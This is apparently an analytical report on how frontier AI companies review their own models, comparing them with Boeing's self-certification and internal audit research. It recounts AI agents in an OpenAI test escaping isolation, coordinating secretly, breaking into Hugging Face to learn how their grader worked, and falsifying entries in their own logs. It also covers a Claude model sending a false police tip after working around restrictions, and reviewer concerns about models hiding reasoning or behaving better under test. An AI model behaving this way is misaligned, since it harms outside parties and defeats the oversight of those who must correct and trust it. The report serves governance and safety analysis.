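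Neither the forum nor OpenAI describes a right for testers to delay a release. OpenAI says that outside results inform its decisions and that payment never depends on those results. But a tester who finds a serious problem shortly before a launch has to persuade the company to wait, and may be unable to warn anyone else until the model is released. Even where European rules call for outside evaluators, the company decides whether to release the model.

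### One assessment, two reviews

In 2025, Anthropic had both its own staff and outsiders review the same risk assessment. The assessment concerned *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave three main reasons:

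- Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while it carried out such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The company then went through nine ways in which sabotage could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors.

This was a practice run for the kind of report Anthropic expected to need for more capable models. Opus 4 was already in use, and no decision under the company's safety policy depended on the result. Anthropic probably found it easier to accept criticism then than it would in the week before a launch.

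The internal reviewers were from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The outside reviewer, METR, had no financial relationship with the company, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Both groups could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

METR started its official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), besides reading the draft, METR staff gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the model had never appeared to underperform on purpose in a test. They also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they would answer the same way. By publication, they had interviewed one such employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

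According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both sets of reviewers endorsed the company's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The internal team disagreed with some of the framing.

METR had three significant disagreements with the final report. It argued that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so a chain of thought that showed no such goal would be weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. It also thought the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals. Finally, it found that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, either of which might be fairly easy if Anthropic took few precautions.

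METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not caused such problems. These reasons will be weaker for more capable models, and Anthropic expected to need stronger assessments for them.

The outside review helped most clearly by correcting a factual claim. METR asked whether Anthropic's training put pressure on the chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

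Anthropic attributes the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and says working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. The internal reviewers had access to the same draft and worked at the company, but apparently had not pointed out the mistake. They may have trusted what colleagues told them about training. METR had to ask for written confirmation of facts that an employee might take for granted, and one of the answers was wrong.

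An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The numbers fell mostly because of Anthropic's revisions and explanations. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews and thought that more discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

METR's review depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so readers cannot check them. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes. METR judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public report were justified, and persuaded the company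 to say more about some of what it had removed.

### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is weak

METR (2026) published another review in March, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

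METR writes that it would have been less confident if customers had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has this kind of evidence when a company decides whether to release a model, so a reviewer who agrees with the company a month later might not have agreed on the day of the launch.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, covers a more serious case of this problem. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The company based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become so good at most of its automated tests that the tests could no longer rule much out.

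The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

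At first, 11 of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer. Anthropic then messaged the other five, whose answers implied a higher risk, and asked them to clarify. Four of them ended up with answers below 50%. The company reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct this.

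Following up with only one group was a larger flaw than the miscount, which was small. If some of the 11 had misunderstood the question in the other direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

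METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which treated full automation of AI research as the danger to rule out. Progress might still accelerate enough to be dangerous if AI did all the coding and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. Anthropic's staff seem to have reached the right answer, perhaps because they knew the model well, but they did not write down evidence that would convince someone else. A board or regulator that had only the report could not have told whether the conclusion was sound.

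Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block publication.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in its August risk report because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Next Web. It added that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not.

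### Looking inside four companies

Most outside tests cover one model around the time of its release, so they can miss what happens inside the company between releases. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and on information each company provided about how its staff used and monitored AI.

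METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months as models improved. No company had published a comparable assessment of both itself and its rivals, and none is able to write one.

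The public report did not need the companies' approval, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could redact their own information, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

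METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies to get access at all. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that were not important to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible, but they probably make the report gentler than METR's private opinion. Refusing payment therefore does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still deny it access next time.

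Outside reviewers can find more problems when they have deeper access to a company. In October 2026, outsiders with deep access to one company found gaps in its internal monitoring, and the company then extended that monitoring.

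## What inquiries into incidents found: OpenAI, Anthropic and Boeing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the tests continued, and OpenAI discovered that its models were involved only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Inquiries into the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing's own employees had helped to certify, found a similar failure. In both cases, some employees knew about a problem, the people who could have stopped the work either didn't hear of it or didn't act, and the company was hurrying to deliver a product.

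### A test without the usual safeguards

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that AI developers share, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before customers get it, so this was part of a deployment-side assessment. Most of the models involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

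The copies were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and began to work together. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the test without the filters that stop customers from using a model for dangerous hacking. This was reasonable, because with the filters on, the test would have measured the filters as well as the model.

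But the models also lacked protections that would not have affected the results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had programs that monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its employees' coding work. It did not run them on these evaluations. A monitor that only reads what a model writes does not change the model's score, so OpenAI could have supervised the tests without making them less accurate.

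The models also worked without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives to customers' versions. When OpenAI later ran a new test with ChatGPT's normal setup, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had a better reason to leave these instructions out, since they might have lowered the score. Still, the least restrained version of the model was used inside the company, where OpenAI's published rules are least extensive. The company's account of the weeks before the break-in does not mention its Safety Advisory Group or its board's safety committee. Both spend much of their effort on releases, and nobody planned to release this model.

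### The warnings

OpenAI's staff came across the problem several times before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | One team saw this, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
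| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service, which had then crashed | Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

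On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found that the company's own agents had used the same stolen credentials as Hugging Face's attackers. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

The entry for 27 June is the most troubling. Two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert, and the people who reviewed it correctly connected the activity to both the test and the message board. Yet eight days later, OpenAI writes, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. They treated the crash as a security fault in one piece of software and fixed it. They didn't find out why models that were supposed to work alone had been cooperating, and within a day of the restart the agents had built a new message board.

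Part of the explanation is probably that nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. A security team looks for intruders and weaknesses in software, while an alignment team studies why models misbehave, and this incident needed both. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual incident categories.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have". The second wording fits the evidence better, since OpenAI's staff had most of the relevant facts by the end of June.

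OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it installed after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the models wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff did not act on an alert on 27 June.

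### Two employees' emails

In September, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints part of the article, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI introduced no additional security measures.

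凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a fuller account of the article in Chinese, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised that it needed to improve its practices faster. In this account, he neither confirms nor disputes the exchange about the release date.

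If the report is right, the employees had found the same gap that OpenAI later identified in its own investigation, and they had told the right people, but they had no power over the decision. Executives of a large company can't stop work for every warning they hear, but they could have responded to this one by adding monitors while the tests continued. That would have taken some computing power and engineers' time.

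Outsiders who reported weaknesses also had trouble being heard. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, at first criticised them for going so far to prove it, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Employees say Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, make many of its day-to-day security decisions.

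### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning. The monitors automatically alert researchers and security staff. Those who receive the most severe alerts may end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

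The 30-minute rule is an improvement because it changes the default. A run with a severe alert is now supposed to stop unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June the run continued unless someone decided it had to stop. This makes it easier for a junior employee to interrupt an expensive experiment, because they are following a rule rather than making an accusation.

The rule for restarting a run is just as important, and OpenAI has said less about it. On 7 July, staff resumed the tests after the software was repaired, although the models' behaviour was still unexplained. OpenAI promises to clarify who approves a restart, but its published plan does not name a role. If the research leader whose project is waiting can approve the restart, the new procedure could fail at that decision, as the old one did.

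OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. At the time, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), and pointed to the hacking abilities of Astra, the unreleased model it had placed at its Critical level. A week later, it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to both Hugging Face and Astra's abilities.

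In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. This may be the best public example of safety objections stopping a release at OpenAI, though there is no sign that the chief executive wanted to release the model.

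At the end of July, however, OpenAI closed the preparedness team, which had assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* first reported the closure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* summarises the story. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The July incident fell between two specialties, and dividing risk assessment by subject seems likely to create more such gaps, though specialists may know their own subject better than a central team does.

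### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. It also corrects OpenAI's initial announcement that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had not earned.

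These agents were trying to deceive the system that checked their work, which is a wider problem for reviewers than a model stealing the answers to one test. Some agents researched how to change the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsified entries. The investigators found no case where an agent had hidden anything important this way, but a reviewer who relies on such records now has to consider that the model may have edited them.

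The inquiry improved greatly because the researchers could say what was missing. OpenAI first gave them two days and about 285 records, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers described the limits of this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them about 1,300 records, which covered almost all the relevant activity on the message board.

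But OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions. Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were outside the scope, so no outsider examined why the warnings of May and June had no effect. The public has only OpenAI's account of that and the accounts of employees who spoke to the press. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although METR stated that the redactions it had not flagged removed nothing important to its conclusions.

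The investigators disclosed two other weaknesses. They knew as they wrote that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They noticed that it often took the point of view of the agents it was studying and tended to describe their deceptions too favorably.

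A public investigation could go further than METR's, because a subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over the emails and meeting notes it left out of that investigation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

After the inquiry, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the company cited a "significant breach of trust" and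 denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny any misconduct. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they write that Korbak followed the policies on outside contacts as they stood at the time, while the company was still developing them. Wang's case involved access to an executive's email. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the access within minutes. The three also asked the company to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

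The published statements aren't enough to tell who is right about the dismissals. But outside investigators depend on employees who know which records exist and are willing to explain them. Whoever helps the investigators in the next inquiry now has a reason to share as little as possible, unless OpenAI writes down what that role allows.

### Anthropic's disclosure in October

Sabin notes that in the weeks after OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

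On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

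In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so they did not discover its source. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable" in *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and customers had been using it since 2025. Safety frameworks concentrate on new models that are more capable than their predecessors, which makes sense for the most severe risks. But a weaker model can also cause trouble if the company connects it to the internet and doesn't monitor it. A review of capabilities alone would have missed this case.

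Suspending internet access is a stronger response than a faster alert because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. But it also makes the tests less realistic, since many customers let their agents use the internet. Anthropic will presumably want to restore access at some point and, as at OpenAI, the company itself will decide when that is safe.

### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

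AI companies began reviewing their own models without anyone assigning them the task, whereas the government assigned aircraft manufacturers part of the review of their own designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, but the law lets it delegate some of this work to private people. It has done so for decades because manufacturers employ far more engineers than it does. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that bringing the work back inside the agency would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

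Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer to act for it, and they answered to FAA specialists for that work. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises the company as a whole. After Boeing received this authorisation in 2009, it chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. These *unit members*, whose salaries Boeing paid, checked whether a design met the safety rules and could approve it on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 unit members.

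The 737 MAX was a new version of a 50-year-old design, and Boeing wanted it ready quickly because its competitor Airbus was already selling a similar aircraft. The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

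The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, who reports to Congress as well as to the department, traced how the FAA approved the plane in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020). The FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A regulator can sensibly delegate more as it becomes familiar with a design, but Boeing was still changing this one. In 2016, it made MCAS more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. FAA flight-test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

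At both Boeing and OpenAI, an organisation had the important information but the people making the decision did not. In Boeing's case, this communication failure occurred partly within the regulator, so moving a decision to a public body does not solve the problem by itself.

### Undue pressure

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found that unit members had sometimes failed to tell the FAA what they knew. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Several unit members learned of this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

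The committee also obtained an internal survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, two years before the first crash. Of the unit members who responded, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 39% figure is high for people whose job was to act as the regulator's representatives, although some of them may have counted ordinary deadlines as undue pressure.

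Managers outside the unit also faced schedule pressure. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, urged the head of the programme to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. He got much the same answer as the two employees at OpenAI, for much the same reason. His warning concerned the factory and not MCAS, so heeding it might not have prevented the crashes.

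In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the inspector general concluded that the FAA's delegation arrangement with Boeing did not ensure that unit members were independent enough. The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The rules had always required Boeing to protect unit members from interference, but they didn't change who wrote the members' performance reviews.

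### The reform of 2020 and the delegation today

Congress kept the system and tightened it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each new unit member and assign its own specialists to advise them. Unit members can speak to the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with them can be fined. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react, which had been wrong for MCAS.

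The act also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit by then, and the panel found that this had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who loses a job in a downturn. In terms of the four meanings of independence, Congress and Boeing had improved the reporting line, but the reviewers' pay and careers still depended on the company.

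The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025. It has been more cautious about the certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for both models, but only in alternating weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This lets the FAA compare what its inspectors find with what Boeing's employees find on similar aircraft.

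Boeing's unit members had stronger formal protection before the crashes than reviewers at AI companies have now. They acted for a regulator, and the law barred the company from pressuring them. AI companies' reviewers act only for their employer, and no regulator approves them or can expect them to report what they find. California protects those who choose to speak to the authorities, but few of Boeing's unit members spoke up even though they could have.

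### How often does self-review work?

Inquiries like these are good at showing how a review fails, because investigators can trace a warning from the person who wrote it to the person who set it aside and ask both for their reasons. They are much worse at showing how often reviews fail, since an inquiry usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

To find out whether schedule pressure makes disasters more likely, someone would have to study both projects that ended well and projects that ended in disaster. Suppose executives put the schedule first in 60 of 100 projects, and that 3 of those 60 end in disaster, along with 2 of the other 40. The disaster rate is 5% in both groups, so the pressure makes no difference in this example. But inquiries into the five disasters would find schedule pressure in three of them, and readers would naturally blame it.

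Boeing's survey is rare evidence of this because the company conducted it before the 737 MAX crashes. Undue pressure seems to have been common among members of Boeing's unit, and most of what they approved has flown safely. In January 2020, a committee of aviation experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation called the certification system effective and advised keeping delegation. American aviation's good safety record supports that view, but it doesn't show how much of the safety is due to company reviewers rather than to pilots, airlines and FAA staff.

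AI companies have no comparable record. The public rarely hears about their successes, such as a reviewer persuading a colleague to stop a bad test. Many of their failures also go unnoticed. In September, for example, OpenAI looked back and discovered unauthorised internet access that everyone had missed.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which models misbehave, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. Such a log would be more useful if it also included warnings that turned out to be harmless and tests that staff stopped in time, because an outsider could then work out how often a company's reviewers catch a problem and how often its executives listen to those reviewers.

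## Studies of whether internal auditors can be independent

Someone would have to check that a company's log of warnings was complete, and in most large companies that would be internal audit. Researchers have compared internal auditors at hundreds of companies, mainly to find out whether companies with better auditors commit less fraud, and on average they do. But the auditors' skill seems to matter at least as much as their independence. In one experiment, auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management.

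### What the profession requires

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Under these standards, the board hires and fires the chief auditor but only gives senior management "input" on the auditor's performance and pay. A chief executive can therefore still give the auditor a poor rating and a small bonus.

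The IIA warns against basing the pay of the rest of the audit staff mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, or on the number of problems they find, which would reward trivial findings. It mentions investments as a possible conflict of interest but does not forbid auditors from owning shares in their employer.

An auditor may not give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. At least once a year, the chief auditor must confirm to the board that the unit is independent and report anything that may have compromised its independence. The IIA's examples include managers withholding records, cutting the unit's budget until it can't do its work, and pressing auditors to suppress or change a finding.

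The board can opt out of much of this. The IIA calls the board's duties "essential conditions", but the chief auditor may agree with the board and management that one of them is unnecessary, if the chief auditor records why. A chief auditor who disagrees can conclude that the audit unit does not meet the standards and show the record to an outside assessor. A professional body has no power over boards, so it can't do much more.

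The outside assessor reviews the internal audit unit at least once every five years and sends the full results directly to the board. Employees from another department of the same company do not count as independent, and neither do two companies that assess each other, but three or more companies may take turns. The audit unit can also assess itself and have an outsider validate the result. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so this interval may be too long for an AI company, even if it is often enough for a company whose business changes slowly.

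### Better auditors and less misconduct

*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) compared the quality of companies' internal audit with signs that managers had adjusted reported profits. Its quality score combined six characteristics: the auditors' experience, certification and training, the size of the audit unit, whether the unit reported to the audit committee, and how much its work focused on finance.

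One of their signs was *abnormal accruals*. An accrual is an entry that a company records before cash moves, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. It is abnormal if it is larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts for that kind of company, which suggests that someone may have moved profit between years. The other sign was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. They found less of both at companies with better internal audit, but a later paper on the same question calls their evidence, which covers 2000 to 2005, mixed.

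Abnormal accruals are often legal. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied more serious behaviour by looking at credible allegations that executives had intentionally broken the law, for instance through fraud or bribery. The allegations came from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. The sample covered 617 companies between 2000 and 2009 and had 1,398 observations, each of one company in one year. Ege scored internal audit much as Prawitt and colleagues had, but replaced the measure of the unit's focus on finance with whether the company used the unit to train future managers.

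Ege published two versions of the main result that at first seem to disagree. In the dissertation, a company with internal audit one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five companies in six) was 0.5 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, compared with a base rate of 1.6%. A summary for the IIA gives a difference of 2.3 points and a base rate of 9.9%.

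The 9.9% is the share of all observations that involved misconduct, whereas the 1.6% seems to be the model's estimate for a company that is average in every other respect. The two results are close in relative terms, with reductions of about 30% and 24%. These reductions are substantial, though even the companies with good auditors had plenty of misconduct.

Ege also found the same pattern in misconduct unrelated to accounting. This makes the study more relevant to AI than most research on internal audit, because an AI company's safety problems seldom appear in its accounts.

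Ege divided internal audit quality into competence and objectivity, and found that only competence was associated with less misconduct. *Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021), a more recent study from Britain, surveyed the heads of internal audit at 115 listed companies outside finance. Companies with better internal audit inflated their profits less, and competence again made a significant difference. But the heads were describing their own departments, so their answers were probably not impartial.

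### Skill and independence together

It would be wrong to conclude from Ege's result that independence doesn't matter. To be useful to a board, an auditor has to notice a problem and then report it. If d is the chance that the auditor detects the problem and r is the chance that the auditor reports a problem once detected, the chance that the board hears of it is

d × r

Extra independence is worth more when auditors are skilled, because the chance that they detect a problem is multiplied by r, the chance that they report it. If a company protects its auditors better and r rises from 50% to 90%, auditors who detect 80% of problems will report 72% of all problems to the board instead of 40%. Auditors who detect only 10% will report 9% instead of 5%. These numbers are invented, but an accountant judging whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough could easily be in the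 second group.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested this idea on 189 chief auditors at large American companies, using data for 2009. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of audit work in the internal audit unit's budget, and independence partly by the audit committee's influence over the unit relative to management's. Their measures of financial reporting again included abnormal accruals. Competence and independence improved reporting only where a company had both.

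The two studies may disagree because they measured independence differently. Earlier research often recorded only whether the chief auditor formally reported to the audit committee, and Abbott and colleagues note that 96% of chief auditors in a previous survey said they did. At that rate, a sample of 189 companies would include only about eight whose chief auditor did not. Ege's measure of quality relied partly on the formal reporting line, so the study may have had too little variation to find an effect even if independence matters a great deal.

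Formal reporting lines can also mislead. Ege quotes a member of one company's audit committee, who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but "In reality, he reports to the CEO." Under the White House accord, AI companies' internal checking teams are supposed to report to a board committee. The research suggests that this is weak evidence of a team's independence, and that it would be more useful to ask who approves the team's budget and its list of audits.

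### What correlation cannot settle

None of these researchers could assign good auditors to some companies and bad ones to others. A well-run company probably hires good auditors and also commits less fraud, and it might have committed just as little with worse auditors. Causation could also run the other way, since an executive who plans to break the law has a reason to keep internal audit weak.

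Ege tried to address this by controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor, and also followed companies after their misconduct became public. During the years of misconduct, these companies had less competent internal auditors than similar companies. Afterwards they hired more experienced and better certified internal auditors, but the auditors' objectivity changed no more than it did at the similar companies.

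This fits the idea that boards believe competent auditors prevent misconduct, but boards may also hire them to satisfy a regulator. In one of Ege's examples, the drug company Amgen committed to setting up an internal audit programme as part of an agreement with a government inspector after marketing two drugs illegally.

Researchers also only know about misconduct that became public. Good auditors might make a company look more honest in the data by preventing misconduct, or by discovering it early enough for the company to deal with it quietly. The difference would be important for an AI company, because a board can prevent harm by quietly fixing a dangerous model but not by covering up an incident.

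The companies in Ege's sample had also answered an IIA survey, so they probably took internal audit more seriously than most. The evidence makes it likely that competent internal auditors help, but the 24% or 30% is better read as an upper estimate of what a company would gain by hiring them.

### When the board is the audience

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides who reports to whom. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors rate the risk of fraud. They varied how high the risk was and whether the auditors would report to the audit committee or to management.

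Norman and her co-authors found that auditors gave lower ratings when they reported to the audit committee, contrary to the standard view that this reporting line lets them be more candid. The explanation offered is that they felt more personally threatened by bringing bad news to the committee. This makes sense if the committee is likely to react strongly. A manager might respond to a warning with a quiet conversation, but the board may investigate executives whom the auditor still has to work with and who may set the auditor's bonus. An auditor whose warning turns out to be wrong is also embarrassed in front of the most powerful people in the company.

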